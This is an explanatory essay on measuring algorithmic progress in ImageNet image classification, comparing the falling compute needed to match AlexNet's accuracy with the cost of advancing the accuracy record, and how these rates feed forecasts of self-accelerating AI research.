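# Catch-up efficiency and frontier advance in image classification: two measures of AI research progress

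## Two ways to measure progress on the same task

Image classification means assigning a photograph to one of a fixed list of categories, such as "strawberry" or "container ship". Neural networks have dominated the field since 2012, and for most of that time researchers have scored their programs on the same test images. This long record lets them measure progress in two ways. One measure is how much computation it takes to train a program to an accuracy that was once the best in the world. The other is the best accuracy itself, and what it takes to raise it. The two can give quite different rates of progress for the same years.

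### ImageNet and AlexNet

The common test comes from ImageNet, a database of hand-labelled photographs that held about 14 million images in 2014. *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014) describes the yearly contest that ran on part of it from 2010. The contest used 1,000 categories, and from 2012 its data stayed fixed at 1,281,167 training images, 50,000 validation images, and 100,000 test images whose labels the organisers kept private. Researchers who report a result "on ImageNet" usually mean this smaller set. The organisers checked 1,500 test images by hand and found five labelling errors.

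Each image has one label, even if it shows several things. A photograph labelled "strawberry" may also contain an apple, and a program cannot tell from the image which of the two the organisers chose as the label. The organisers therefore allowed five guesses. Top-5 accuracy is the share of test images whose correct label is among a program's first five guesses, while top-1 accuracy counts only the first guess. Error is 100% minus accuracy, so 80% accuracy is 20% error.

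The winning entry had a top-5 error of 28.2% in 2010 and 25.8% in 2011. In 2012, Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton of the University of Toronto entered a neural network with 60 million adjustable numbers, now known as AlexNet, and got 16.4%. The runner-up had 26.2%. Russakovsky and colleagues record that the vast majority of entries in 2013 used networks of the same general type.

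Measurements of progress usually start with AlexNet because the current approach took off with it and the test it was scored on remained in use. Hernandez and Brown (2020) give essentially these reasons for choosing it in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*. However, "AlexNet-level accuracy" can refer to different figures. The contest result corresponds to 83.6% top-5 accuracy, but Hernandez and Brown set their target at 79.1%, the accuracy of the version they trained themselves. Erdil and Besiroglu (2022), in *Algorithmic progress in computer vision*, use top-1 accuracy, on which AlexNet scores about 63%.

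### What a training run costs

A neural network's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, start out with more or less random values. During a training run, the network processes an image, and a program compares its output with the correct label and shifts every parameter slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error. This repeats over the whole training set, usually many times, and each pass through the set is called an epoch.

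All of this is arithmetic, and the usual measure of its cost is the number of floating-point operations, or FLOP. One FLOP is a single operation, such as an addition or a multiplication, on numbers in the format that computers use for fractions. The total for a training run is its training compute. (A chip's speed, in operations per second, is a different quantity with a confusingly similar abbreviation.) Working out the corrections takes about twice as many operations as processing the image in the first place, so Erdil and Besiroglu give the rule

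training compute = 3 × (FLOP to process one image) × (images in the set) × (epochs).

They put AlexNet's total at 4.7 × 10^17 FLOP. OpenAI's post accompanying Hernandez and Brown's paper gives 3.1 teraflop/s-days (a trillion operations a second for 3.1 days), or about 2.7 × 10^17 FLOP. Neither source explains the gap. It does little harm to a comparison over time as long as every figure is counted the same way.

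### One graph, several readings

Progress in image classification can be shown on a graph with accuracy on the vertical axis and training compute on the horizontal axis, where each step multiplies compute by ten. Training the best methods of 2012 in both small and large runs, then joining the results, gives a scaling curve. It climbs and then flattens, since accuracy cannot pass 100%. The best methods of 2015 and 2019 each have their own curve. If methods have improved, the later curves reach a given accuracy further to the left, with less compute.

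Catch-up efficiency measures how much less compute is needed to reach an accuracy that somebody has already reached. On the graph, it is how far to the left each new curve crosses a horizontal line drawn at that accuracy. This distance gives the factor by which the required compute has fallen. The rate of progress can be summarized by the halving time, the time in which the compute needed for that accuracy drops by half. If the required compute falls to an eighth in four years, it has halved three times, so the halving time is 16 months, or equivalently, efficiency doubles every 16 months. Hernandez and Brown found this rate for AlexNet-level accuracy, where the required compute fell 44-fold between 2012 and 2019.

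The same curves, read vertically, also show how much accuracy has risen at a fixed compute budget. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) describes both ways of thinking about algorithmic progress, as a reduction in the compute needed to reach a given capability or as a gain in capability when compute is held constant.

The frontier is the highest point on the graph that anyone has reached. *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) lists the winning top-5 errors after AlexNet's 16.4% as 6.7% in 2014, 3.57% in 2015 and 2.25% in 2017, after which the organisers retired the classification contest. A trained person gets about 5% of the images wrong. Frontier advance is the improvement in the record together with the resources used to achieve it. The definition has to include resources because a better method, a much larger training run, or both can break a record, and the accuracy figure alone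 does not distinguish these cases.

Accuracy is also an awkward unit because equal gains can remove very different shares of the remaining errors. A gain of five percentage points removes a bit less than half of them if accuracy starts at 89%, but nearly all of them if it starts at 94.99%. Hernandez and Brown give nearly this same comparison as a reason to hold accuracy fixed and measure the training compute needed to reach it.

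A network can do well on one measure and badly on the other. Hernandez and Brown plotted accuracy against compute used for several networks as they trained. GoogLeNet, the 2014 contest winner, was more accurate than AlexNet at every amount of compute, so it raised the accuracy record and reduced the compute needed to match AlexNet. VGG-11, another network of that period, ended up more accurate than AlexNet but needed more compute to reach each level of accuracy that AlexNet could reach. Someone tracking only the compute needed to match AlexNet would have counted VGG-11 as a step backwards.

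OpenAI describes a typical "tick tock" pattern in which a new capability first takes a lot of compute to achieve, and refinements then reduce the compute it needs. On this view, the frontier and catch-up measurements cover different stages of the same process, and those stages may run at different speeds.

### The comparison nobody has run

Much of the disagreement is about a third quantity, frontier efficiency. This is how much less compute today's methods need to reach record accuracy than older methods would have needed if scaled up to match it. On the graph, it is the horizontal distance between the point where today's method reached the record and the point where the 2012 curve, extended to the right, would reach the same height.

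The extended part of the curve is hypothetical, because nobody trained an AlexNet-style network large enough to match the best network of 2017. If somebody had done so in 2012, that network would have set the record then, and later networks that needed less compute would only have been catching up with it. The quantity is therefore meaningful only if the run never took place. Hernandez and Brown considered asking what an elite team in 2012 could have done with a great deal of compute, but set the idea aside because nobody can observe the answer. They also mention a substitute, which is to have able physicists and mathematicians who do not know modern methods work on the problems without access to recent results, but this would be very expensive.

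Researchers can extrapolate by training networks of one design at several sizes, fitting a curve to the results, and extending it. The answer depends heavily on the shape of the curve. Suppose a 2012 design starts at AlexNet's 16.4% error and, in this made-up case, has to reach 2.25%. It needs about 730 times as much compute if every tenfold increase halves the error, but nearly 80,000 times as much if every tenfold increase removes only a third of the error. If the design's error levels off above 2.25%, no amount of compute is enough and the efficiency gain is infinite. Data from small runs may not distinguish these cases well.

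Effective compute is physical compute multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms that use it, so a lab with ten times the physical compute and algorithms four times as efficient has forty times the effective compute. OpenAI compares this to adjusting dollars for inflation, since a FLOP in 2019 accomplished more than a FLOP in 2012. Algorithmic improvement that has the same effect as adding physical compute is called compute-augmenting progress.

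Hernandez and Brown define the gain in efficiency as how much cheaper it is to train the models of interest in 2018 than it would have been to "scale up" 2012 models to the same capability. Scaling up includes more parameters, more data and some tuning, "but nothing more clever than that". This is a definition of frontier efficiency. In their calculation, however, they multiply the 300,000-fold growth in compute of the largest AI training runs between 2012 and 2018 by 25, the efficiency gain at AlexNet-level accuracy over the same years, to get 7.5 million. They therefore use a catch-up rate from image classification in place of a frontier rate for AI as a whole. They call this section more speculative than the rest of their paper and think that 25 is probably too low. The substitution matters a good deal when the number is used in a forecast.

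### Why a forecaster cares which rate it is

The forecasts concern AI systems that do AI research. If such systems improve the software they run on, each improvement yields more research. Whether this process speeds up or slows to a stop depends on the returns parameter, r, which is the number of times software efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort doubles once. Cumulative effort is all the research done so far, so each doubling takes as much work as everything before it.

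Suppose that AI systems do all the research on a fixed stock of computers. Doubling the efficiency of the software then doubles the research done per month, because the same machines can run twice as many automated researchers. (This assumes that software that needs less compute to train also needs less compute to run.) Call each doubling of cumulative effort a round. Each round takes twice as much work as the last. With r = 1, efficiency also doubles each round, so all rounds take the same time. With r = 1.5, efficiency rises about 2.8-fold per round, and each round takes about 71% as long as the last. With r = 0.5, efficiency rises only 1.4-fold, and each round takes 41% longer than the last. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) describes the same three cases: progress fades when r is below 1, holds its pace when r is exactly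 1, and accelerates for as long as r stays above 1.

Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, puts it as a matter of costs and payments. Above 1, a doubling of research effort brings in more than enough to pay for the next doubling. (Tadepalli uses "effective compute" in a different sense, for the compute that runs automated researchers rather than the compute that trains a model.)

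To estimate r from history, one divides the growth rate of efficiency by the growth rate of research effort. The choice of efficiency measure can determine whether the same history implies that the process speeds up or slows down. Suppose, for illustration, that research effort on image classification had doubled every year. If efficiency doubled every 16 months, as it did at AlexNet-level accuracy, r would be 0.75 and the process would slow down. Erdil and Besiroglu, who fitted a statistical model to ImageNet results, estimate a doubling time of about nine months. At that rate, r would be 1.33 and the process would speed up. For AI more broadly, Tadepalli's central estimate of the returns to efficiency is 1.07, close enough to 1 that a modest change in the measured rate could bring it below 1.

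### Three views, and what divides them

Hernandez and Brown measure progress at an accuracy that an older network had already reached, so researchers can train both the old network and a new one and count the operations each uses. The rival view is that the rate should be measured at the frontier, because research mainly aims for results that nobody has had before, even if part of the comparison must then be estimated. Erdil and Besiroglu fit one family of curves to models from many years and use them to estimate both rates.

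Much of the disagreement is about whether efficiency gains at AlexNet's accuracy carry over to training a network meant to set a record. Another question is whether the followers could have reached an old accuracy with so few resources if no leader had gone first. A third is whether to measure those resources in operations, hours of training time, or dollars. Forecasters also have to decide whether a model of AI systems doing AI research needs the falling amount of resources required to reproduce an existing result or the amount required to achieve the next one.

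## The case for tracking the cost of an old accuracy

Anyone with a few graphics chips can check a claim about how much compute it takes to reach an old accuracy. The designs of AlexNet and the networks researchers usually compare with it are public. Both training runs in the comparison actually take place, whereas the comparison behind frontier efficiency includes at least one run that doesn't.

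Computer scientists have long compared algorithms by counting the operations each needs for the same result. To sort n items, quicksort needs on average a number of operations proportional to n log n, while many other methods need a number proportional to n². All of them produce the same sorted list, so the method with fewer operations is better. Hernandez and Brown note that this analysis does not quite work for neural networks, because the networks' answers are only approximately right and nobody has a clear measure of how hard a set of photographs is to classify. They therefore compare networks at a fixed accuracy.

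Tracking the compute needed to reach an old accuracy gives a ratio, such as "ten times less compute", that can be compared across tasks. Record scores can't be compared this way because researchers score image classifiers in percentages, translation programs in BLEU points and game-playing programs in Elo points. Records also hardly move once the best programs all score near the top of a test, while the compute needed to reach a given score can keep falling. By Hernandez and Brown's count, programs took 15 years to match people on MNIST, a test of handwritten digits, and 7 years on ImageNet, but only 9 months on GLUE, a set of language tests.

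A ratio can also be combined with trends in hardware. Moore's law, in the version OpenAI uses, is the long-observed halving of the price of computation every two years, which comes to a factor of 11 over seven years. If the algorithms need 44 times less compute over the same period, the two gains multiply, and the price of training a network to AlexNet's accuracy falls almost 500-fold. OpenAI adds that hardware prices have lately fallen more slowly than this. No similar calculation is possible with a rise of three percentage points in the record accuracy.

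An older field, mixed-integer programming, provides a good precedent. It means finding the best plan when some of the quantities must be whole numbers, such as how many trucks to send where. Robert Bixby collected 1,892 real problems of this kind and timed successive releases of commercial software on them, using the same hardware throughout. The total time halved about every 13 months for 21 years. Hernandez and Brown, who reproduce this result, warn that Bixby had a reason to want a large number because he ran Gurobi, which sold some of the software. However, he also cut off each search at 30,000 seconds, which understated the older programs' solving times and made the measured gain smaller.

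A fixed target also gives small research groups something to compete for. A new accuracy record may take a training run that only a few companies can afford, but a group with a modest budget can still find a way to reach an old one with less compute. OpenAI remarks that academic institutions often make such contributions, and argues that the networks they produce are promising candidates for scaling up. Reporting the result takes almost no extra work, because every training run already yields a record of accuracy over the course of training, called a learning curve. The compute needed to reach AlexNet's accuracy can be read from that curve.

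Finally, a slowdown would be easy to recognise. Hernandez and Brown suggest that if efficiency began to double only every five years, most people would conclude that algorithmic progress had slowed.

### Retraining the old networks

Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown made the first measurement of this kind for image classification while at OpenAI. They compared sixteen networks, from AlexNet onwards. They trained open-source versions of most of these from scratch, mainly using the examples that come with PyTorch, a neural network library, and its suggested settings. For EfficientNet, the most recent network, they used learning curves from Mingxing Tan, one of its designers.

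For each network, they calculated training compute in the usual way, multiplying the FLOP per image by the images per epoch and the number of epochs, but counted only the epochs the network needed to match AlexNet's accuracy.

AlexNet uses 0.77 billion operations per image, and its training run covered 1.28 million images in each of 90 epochs, for a total of about 8.9 × 10^16 operations. The table of results also includes the rule's factor of three, which the printed formula omits, bringing AlexNet's total to 2.7 × 10^17 FLOP. The table labels its figures as teraflop/s-days, but they are in units of 10^15 operations. Neither slip affects the ratios between networks.

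The target of 79.1% top-5 accuracy is lower than the 83.0% reported in AlexNet's own paper. Some of the gap may come from the scoring, because Hernandez and Brown scored each network on a single crop from the centre of every test image, and not all of the original papers did. The gap isn't a problem for their comparison, because they took the target from their own AlexNet rather than from the old paper.

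They trained on images in groups of 256 for up to 90 epochs, with few adjustments from one design to the next. As a check, they tried three starting values and three rates of decline for the learning rate (the size of the steps by which training shifts the parameters) on the ResNet-18 network. PyTorch's suggested values did best.

### From 90 epochs to 4

Six of the sixteen networks held the efficiency record at some point. For each of the six, the table shows the factors by which it reduced the number of epochs and the compute per epoch relative to AlexNet, and the product of the two factors. The factors come from Hernandez and Brown, and the dates from OpenAI's *Algorithmic Efficiency SOTA Submissions*, a public table of efficiency records ("SOTA" stands for "state of the art").

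| Network | Date | Reduction in epochs | Reduction in compute per epoch | Total reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | June 2012 | 1× | 1× | 1× |
| GoogLeNet | September 2014 | 11× | 0.38× | 4.3× |
| MobileNet | April 2017 | 8.2× | 1.35× | 11× |
| ShuffleNet | July 2017 | 3.8× | 5.5× | 21× |
| ShuffleNet v2 | June 2018 | 4.5× | 5.5× | 25× |
| EfficientNet-b0 | May 2019 | 22× | 2.0× | 44× |

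The networks reduced training compute in different ways. GoogLeNet does about 2.6 times as much arithmetic per image as AlexNet, but it needs only 8 epochs to match AlexNet's accuracy. ShuffleNet v2 takes 20 epochs and uses less than a fifth of AlexNet's operations per image. EfficientNet-b0 needs only 4 epochs, 22 times fewer than AlexNet, and does half the arithmetic per image, which together give the 44-fold fall.

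Progress was less regular than "a halving every 16 months" suggests. Two and a half years went by between GoogLeNet and MobileNet, in which the required compute fell about 2.5-fold. ShuffleNet then nearly halved it again in eleven weeks. With only six points, the 16 months is an average over a few jumps, and a start or end date a year earlier or later could change it noticeably. (The two end points alone, 44-fold in seven years, give 15.4 months.)

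ResNet-50, from 2015, is one of the ten networks that never held the efficiency record. Its final top-5 accuracy was 92.9%, against 89.5% for GoogLeNet, but it needed nearly twice as much compute as GoogLeNet to reach AlexNet's accuracy. ShuffleNet and EfficientNet, which did set efficiency records, use its main idea. An advance that first appears in a large network can therefore take years to reduce the compute needed to reach an old accuracy, and the reduction is then credited to a different network.

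Hernandez and Brown estimate that total AI investment also grew about fivefold between 2012 and 2018, and they think this probably helped keep efficiency rising at the rate they observed. Efficiency doubled every 16 months while research effort was growing fast, and it might well have risen more slowly if effort had stayed constant.

### Where the savings came from

Hernandez and Brown credit five techniques, including sparsity, which means leaving out most of the possible connections between the parts of a network so that it does less arithmetic. GoogLeNet's designers named sparsity as their main inspiration, and ShuffleNet's largely credited a sparser version of a common operation that mixes the information at each point of an image. Since GoogLeNet alone was 4.3 times as efficient as AlexNet, Hernandez and Brown attribute at least that much of ShuffleNet v2's 25-fold gain to sparsity.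 This leaves a factor of 5.8 for two other techniques, batch normalization and residual connections.

Batch normalization rescales the numbers that pass from one layer of a network to the next, so that their average and spread stay steady over each group of training images. This lets training take larger steps without becoming unstable. Its inventors reported needing 14 times fewer operations to match Inception, a network in the GoogLeNet family. Hernandez and Brown tried a few times to train a ShuffleNet without batch normalization, and the network did not learn at all.

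A residual connection adds a block's input to its output. The block then only has to learn what to change in its input, which makes networks with many layers much easier to train.

The remaining two techniques determine a network's shape and size. In architecture search, a program tries many designs and keeps the good ones, a job researchers previously did by hand. EfficientNet's designers gave architecture search much of the credit for their network, which was 1.8 times as efficient as ShuffleNet v2 at AlexNet's accuracy. (The 44-fold figure excludes the compute used for the search itself.) Appropriate scaling means matching the network's size to the target accuracy. Because ResNet-50 was larger than necessary for AlexNet's accuracy, Hernandez and Brown could reach that accuracy with 2.1 times less compute just by reducing the network's depth by a factor of 1.4, its width by 1.2 and its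 image resolution by 1.3.

This breakdown is much less reliable than the total. Measuring what each technique contributes requires removing them one at a time while keeping the network's size constant, and Hernandez and Brown did only some of this. Otherwise they relied on what the designers credited, and they note that designers have an incentive to emphasize whatever is new. The separate gains also don't multiply to give the combined gain. Multiplying the 14-fold gain from batch normalization by the 4.3-fold gain from sparsity gives 60, but a network that uses both, along with residual connections, shows only a 25-fold gain. Part of the mismatch may come from different accuracy targets, since the 14-fold figure is for matching Inception's accuracy.

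None of the five techniques is specific to photographs, which is one reason to hope that the measurement reflects progress in AI more generally. Hernandez and Brown found faster rates in other tasks. In translation from English to French, an older program used 4.0 × 10^19 FLOP in training. Three years later, the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, matched its performance after a fifth of a training run that took 3.3 × 10^18 FLOP in total, a 61-fold reduction. They also report an 8-fold reduction in a year for the board game Go and a 5-fold reduction in two months for the video game Dota 2. Each of these last two gains was largely the work of a single group, and Hernandez and Brown treat them as different from the progress of a whole research community.

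### A higher accuracy, and the cost of using a network

AlexNet's accuracy may be an unusually easy target, and the compute needed to reach a harder one may have fallen at a different rate. Hernandez and Brown had the same concern, so they made what they call a shallow check at ResNet-50's accuracy, 92.9%. EfficientNet-b1, a slightly larger version of the network in the table, took 71 epochs to reach it. They report that EfficientNet-b1 needed 10 times less compute than ResNet-50, with a halving time of 17 months. They were surprised that this was so close to the 16 months at AlexNet's level.

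The close match depends on a halving time of 17 months, which the underlying numbers don't support. A 10-fold reduction in compute over four years, the period OpenAI states, is a halving every 14 months. The papers on ResNet-50 and EfficientNet appeared about three and a half years apart, which would make it 13 months. OpenAI's public table lists 17 teraflop/s-days for ResNet-50 and 0.75 for EfficientNet-b1, a 23-fold reduction that gives a halving time of 9 to 11 months, although the same row lists the reduction as 10-fold. OpenAI does not explain the difference. All of these halving times are shorter than 17 months, so the check gives some support to the view that the compute needed to reach a harder target fell at least as fast. But it rests on only two networks and can't show that the rate is the same at every accuracy.

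Hernandez and Brown also looked at inference, the use of a trained network on new images. ShuffleNet matched AlexNet's accuracy with 18 times less compute per image after five years, a halving every 15 months. EfficientNet-b0 matched ResNet-50 with 10 times less after three and a half years, a halving every 13 months. They cautiously conclude that training and inference may improve at similar rates. Estimates of the returns parameter r that rely on training efficiency depend on this being true. Again there are only two comparisons, and both involve networks designed to be small. It would not have been surprising if such designs had reduced inference compute faster than training compute, so the similarity is mildly reassuring.

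### How firm is the 44?

AlexNet reached 78.8% accuracy after 62 epochs, and the other 28 epochs added only 0.3 percentage points. If training had stopped at epoch 62, Hernandez and Brown would have calculated a 30-fold gain instead of a 44-fold one. Their estimate therefore depends partly on how long AlexNet was trained, and the extra epochs push it up. Some version of this problem will affect any baseline, because a network reaches its own final accuracy on the flat end of its learning curve, while a better network passes the same accuracy when it is still improving quickly. Hernandez and Brown flag the issue but saw no way to correct for it without making the measurement much harder to explain. A target a little below AlexNet's final accuracy would presumably help.

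The learning rate is harder to deal with. Researchers usually kept it constant for 30 epochs and then cut it tenfold. Accuracy jumps right after the cut, so many of the networks passed AlexNet's accuracy at exactly epoch 31. Hernandez and Brown replaced the sudden cuts with a smooth decline for every network they trained except AlexNet. This made little difference to the final accuracy, but it often raised the measured efficiency by a factor of 2 to 4. Tan made a similar adjustment to EfficientNet by running a version with a shorter warm-up, the initial period in which the learning rate rises gradually, of one epoch instead of the usual five. The four epochs in the table are fewer than the usual warm-up alone would have taken.

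Smoothing also raises the estimate, but it is less clearly a mistake. If the question is how little compute the methods of 2019 need to reach 79.1%, it makes sense to remove the pile-up at epoch 31, which is an accident of a schedule that people designed for a different purpose. But AlexNet kept its old schedule. A smoother one might have reduced AlexNet's compute too, in which case part of the factor of 44 would come from the schedule rather than the networks.

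Other choices push the estimate down. AlexNet's creators tuned it to be as accurate as possible, and it reached 79.1%. The designers of later networks were aiming for much higher accuracies, and Hernandez and Brown did very little tuning to get those networks to 79.1% quickly. More tuning could only have increased the measured gain. Shrinking ResNet-50 reduced its compute 2.1-fold, which suggests how much more might be available, although they believe ShuffleNet v2 and EfficientNet-b0 were already close to the right size. They also understand that their version of AlexNet started training from better-chosen parameter values than the original, which would understate the baseline's compute. And they count only operations, so the estimate leaves out savings from simpler number formats or from keeping chips busier.

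Hernandez and Brown conclude that their approach underestimates algorithmic progress, mainly because they think reaching a new capability for the first time counts for more than later reducing the compute it takes. That argument doesn't concern how much the compute needed to reach an old accuracy has fallen. Their estimate of that fall, a factor of 44, has errors in both directions, and it isn't obvious which are larger.

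The halving time is not very sensitive to them, since it depends on the logarithm of the total gain. A 30-fold gain over seven years is a halving every 17 months. If tuning had doubled the gain to 88-fold, the halving time would be 13 months. Dividing the 44-fold gain by four, about the harshest correction the learning-rate result could justify, gives 24 months. So a halving time of between one and two years looks fairly safe for this period, and "16 months" is more precise than the method allows. The range still matters for forecasting, because going from 15.4 to 24 months would lower an estimate of the returns parameter r by more than a third.

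### What has updated it since 2019

OpenAI announced in 2020 that it would track efficiency records publicly and invited other researchers to send in theirs. Submissions had to show the calculation and, for image classification, use no training data other than ImageNet. As of June 2025, the table had no entry later than EfficientNet's from May 2019. No one seems to have published an extension of either series, at AlexNet's or ResNet-50's accuracy, covering the years up to 2026. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) still gave the 44-fold fall as its example for image classification. For language models, it gave a rate covering more recent years, with the required compute halving about every eight months since 2012.

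The lack of new entries caused some trouble for forecasters. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament in which 169 people, about half of them "superforecasters" with strong forecasting records, answered questions about catastrophic risks and related trends. One question asked how far training efficiency at AlexNet's level would have improved by the end of 2024 and by 2030. According to Hadshar's *XPT forecasts on some direct approach model inputs*, one team extended the old trend and got 382-fold for 2024 and 9,768-fold for 2030. Another noticed that nobody had submitted anything to OpenAI's table, and took this as a possible sign that researchers had lost interest in efficiency. Some forecasters argued that image classifiers would soon be good enough that nobody would bother to reduce the compute needed to train them, or that learning to recognise a thousand kinds of object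 must require some minimum amount of computation. Others argued that efficiency would matter more as networks grew and compute became scarce.

The superforecasters' median answers implied a halving every 1.6 years (about 19 months) between 2024 and 2030, somewhat slower than the historical 16 months. Hadshar, in *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs*, compares this with the 2 to 3.5 years that Ajeya Cotra, then at the foundation Open Philanthropy, had assumed in a forecast of when AI would transform the economy. Hadshar cautions that the two are hard to compare, partly because Cotra expected progress on a narrow task to be easier than progress towards AI general enough to transform the economy. This is a fair objection to using the AlexNet series as a stand-in for AI as a whole, however accurate the measurements are.

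Even the 2024 half of the question may be difficult to settle. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reviews the first 38 of the tournament's 172 questions to have known outcomes, and it mentions no outcome for this one. This shows a practical weakness in the case for a fixed target. The cost of an old accuracy can be measured, but somebody has to do it, and researchers get little recognition for training another network to 79.1%. If no results are reported, there may have been rapid progress or none, or people may have moved on to other things.

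Later work has used the method more than it has extended the series. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* looks for newer AI models that matched an earlier model's estimated capability with less training compute, and uses the results as a sanity check on estimates from a statistical model. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), however, found in experiments on language models that some improvements save a larger share of compute in large runs than in small ones. When such improvements are present, the measured rate of progress depends strongly on which older algorithm serves as the reference. If the same holds for images, the figure of 44 reflects the choice of AlexNet as the reference as much as the progress made in the following seven years.

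Forecasters still want numbers of this kind. Tadepalli pools four estimates of progress at a fixed task and performance level for the efficiency half of a model of self-accelerating AI research. The main estimate is based on the inference compute needed to reach a set score on graduate-level science questions. Existing estimates of the rate of efficiency progress differ by an order of magnitude. In Tadepalli's simulations, knowing this rate exactly would remove 45% of the uncertainty about whether the process can sustain itself, while knowing all the other inputs together would remove 24%.

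## The case for measuring at the frontier

Researchers can track the compute needed to reach a given accuracy only after somebody has reached it. AlexNet therefore starts its own series at 1×, which leaves out any savings over earlier programs. Yet it won the 2012 contest by almost ten percentage points, and the runner-up did slightly worse than the previous year's winner. Matching AlexNet with the older programs would presumably have taken far more compute, if they could have matched it at all. The 44-fold fall in compute covers only later improvements, which Hernandez and Brown consider the main reason it understates progress.

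Advocates of measuring at the frontier think the progress that catch-up efficiency misses may well be larger than the progress it captures. Catch-up efficiency gives no credit to a method that makes something possible for the first time, and gives all of it to later work that does the same thing with less compute. This seems backwards if the point of research is to do what nobody could do before.

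### Savings before the first success

Hernandez and Brown compare DQN, a 2013 program that learned to play Atari video games, with AlphaGo, which beat one of the world's best Go players in 2016. They think a DQN simply scaled up until it played Go as well as AlphaGo "could easily have needed 1000x or more times as much compute". This is an informed guess, since nobody has tried it and they don't show a calculation. Part of the thousandfold difference would probably come from AlphaGo's specialisation in Go, since DQN had to cope with many different games.

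Hernandez and Brown also reason from an extreme case. Far enough back in time, the only known way to solve a problem is brute-force search, trying every possible answer. If someone had tried to build AlexNet by testing every combination of its 60 million parameters, with only two possible values for each, the number of combinations would have about 18 million digits, while the number of operations in AlexNet's training run has 18. The efficiency gain from brute force to AlexNet is so large that the later 44-fold gain is negligible by comparison. They take this as some support for the claim that efficiency often improves faster before a capability first appears than afterwards.

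This argument is rather weak support for the claim, because it is about the total saving and the claim is about when the saving happened. Almost all of the saving over brute force came from adjusting parameters gradually in the direction that reduces the error, and in 1989 researchers were already training networks this way to read handwritten postcodes. The total saving therefore doesn't show how fast efficiency was improving around 2012. A better argument is that first successes tend to come soon after methods have improved, so the period just before one probably contains an unusually large saving.

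But a first success can also come from better hardware. Thompson, Greenewald and colleagues (2020), in *The Computational Limits of Deep Learning*, trace the turning point for neural networks to the move to graphics chips, which by 2012 gave a speed-up of more than 35 times. Some of AlexNet's lead came from a computation its rivals weren't equipped to run.

Hernandez and Brown suggest that a new capability might represent an efficiency gain of 100-fold or more. Suppose the methods behind AlexNet had cut the compute needed by a factor of 100 between 2010 and 2012. Combined with the later 44-fold fall, that would be a 4,400-fold reduction over nine years, or a halving about every 9 months instead of every 16. However, the factor of 100 is as much a guess as the factor of 1,000 for Go.

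### Scaling up the methods of 2012

To replace these guesses with an estimate, researchers must work out how much compute a team in 2012 would have needed to set a later record, if it had unlimited computers but only the ideas available at the time. No team was in that position, so they usually extrapolate the scaling curve of the 2012 methods until it reaches the later record.

Hernandez and Brown recommend this approach partly because Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues showed in 2020 that the error of language models follows a power law over several orders of magnitude of compute. Under a power law, every tenfold increase in compute removes the same share of the remaining error. If this continues to hold at larger scales, a few small training runs are enough to estimate how much compute a very large one would need.

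The problem starts when the old method levels off. The equation that Erdil and Besiroglu fitted to ImageNet results allows for this, and it can be used to estimate the value of the imaginary team's work. The table shows what their central estimates imply for a 2012 method trained on AlexNet's 1.28 million images.

| Target top-1 accuracy | Compute needed, relative to AlexNet |
|---|---|
| 80% | 100,000× |
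| 84% | 450 million× |
| 85% | 270 billion× |
| 86% | no amount is enough |

Under the equation, 2012 methods have a ceiling of 85.6% on that training set. A hundred times as many photographs would raise that ceiling only to about 89%, still below today's record. Taken literally, the equation implies an infinite gain in efficiency since 2012. Erdil and Besiroglu don't make this calculation, and they warn that the equation may fail far from the data they fitted it to. But they say early models might need "arbitrary amounts of compute" to match the best recent ones.

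The estimated rate of progress is just as unstable. Using their equation, Erdil and Besiroglu estimate that the required compute halves every 7.7 months for 60% accuracy, 6.7 months for 80%, 5.4 months for 84%, and 0.67 months, or about 20 days, for 88%. The old methods are so close to their ceiling at 88% that a small improvement replaces an enormous amount of hypothetical compute, so the 20-day figure does not show that vision research was moving that fast.

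A simulation by Thompson and colleagues shows how levelling off can happen. They generated artificial data that depended on 10 of 1,000 possible factors, and compared several ways of learning which factors mattered. An "expert" model used only 10 factors, 9 of them correct. It learned quickly from little data, then stopped improving because more data could not make up for the missing factor. A flexible model that included all 1,000 factors needed 1,500 observations to match the performance that a model given the right 10 reached with 15. A standard technique for discouraging unnecessary factors cut the 1,500 to 175. Eventually the flexible model overtook the expert one.

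The programs that AlexNet beat were a bit like the expert model, since they relied heavily on visual features that people had designed by hand. If they were close to their ceiling in 2012, then AlexNet's saving over them has no finite value. Hernandez and Brown foresaw this problem and advise looking at the whole graph of performance against compute when a single ratio would be astronomical. This is sensible, but a forecaster needs a growth rate, not a graph, to use the formula for the returns parameter r.

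### What the records cost

The records themselves don't depend on extrapolation. The next table lists six models that raised the best top-1 accuracy. AlexNet's figures come from Erdil and Besiroglu, and those for the next four models come from OpenCodePapers' *image classification on imagenet*, a public list of results. The last score comes from *Symbolic Discovery of Optimization Algorithms* (Chen, Liang and colleagues, 2023). The dates show when each paper first appeared, but some scores may come from later revisions.

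| Model | Date | Top-1 accuracy | Parameters | Training data | Training compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 2012 | 63% | 60 million | ImageNet | 4.7 × 10^17 |
| NoisyStudent | November 2019 | 88.4% | 480 million | ImageNet and unlabelled photographs | roughly 2 × 10^22 |
| Meta Pseudo Labels | March 2020 | 90.2% | 480 million | ImageNet and unlabelled photographs | – |
| Model soups (BASIC-L) | March 2022 | 90.98% | 2.4 billion | Captioned images, then ImageNet | – |
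| CoCa | May 2022 | 91.0% | 2.1 billion | Captioned images, then ImageNet | – |
| BASIC-L with Lion | February 2023 | 91.1% | 2.4 billion | Captioned images, then ImageNet | – |

The last column is mostly empty because papers rarely report total training compute. Thompson and colleagues had the same problem, as did Erdil and Besiroglu. The NoisyStudent figure is a rough estimate. Thompson and colleagues report that it trained on about 1,000 of Google's TPU chips for six days. Each chip can do about 120 trillion operations a second, and Erdil and Besiroglu often assume that a training run achieves 30% of peak speed. On that assumption, NoisyStudent used about 40,000 times as much compute as AlexNet, which trained on two graphics chips for five or six days.

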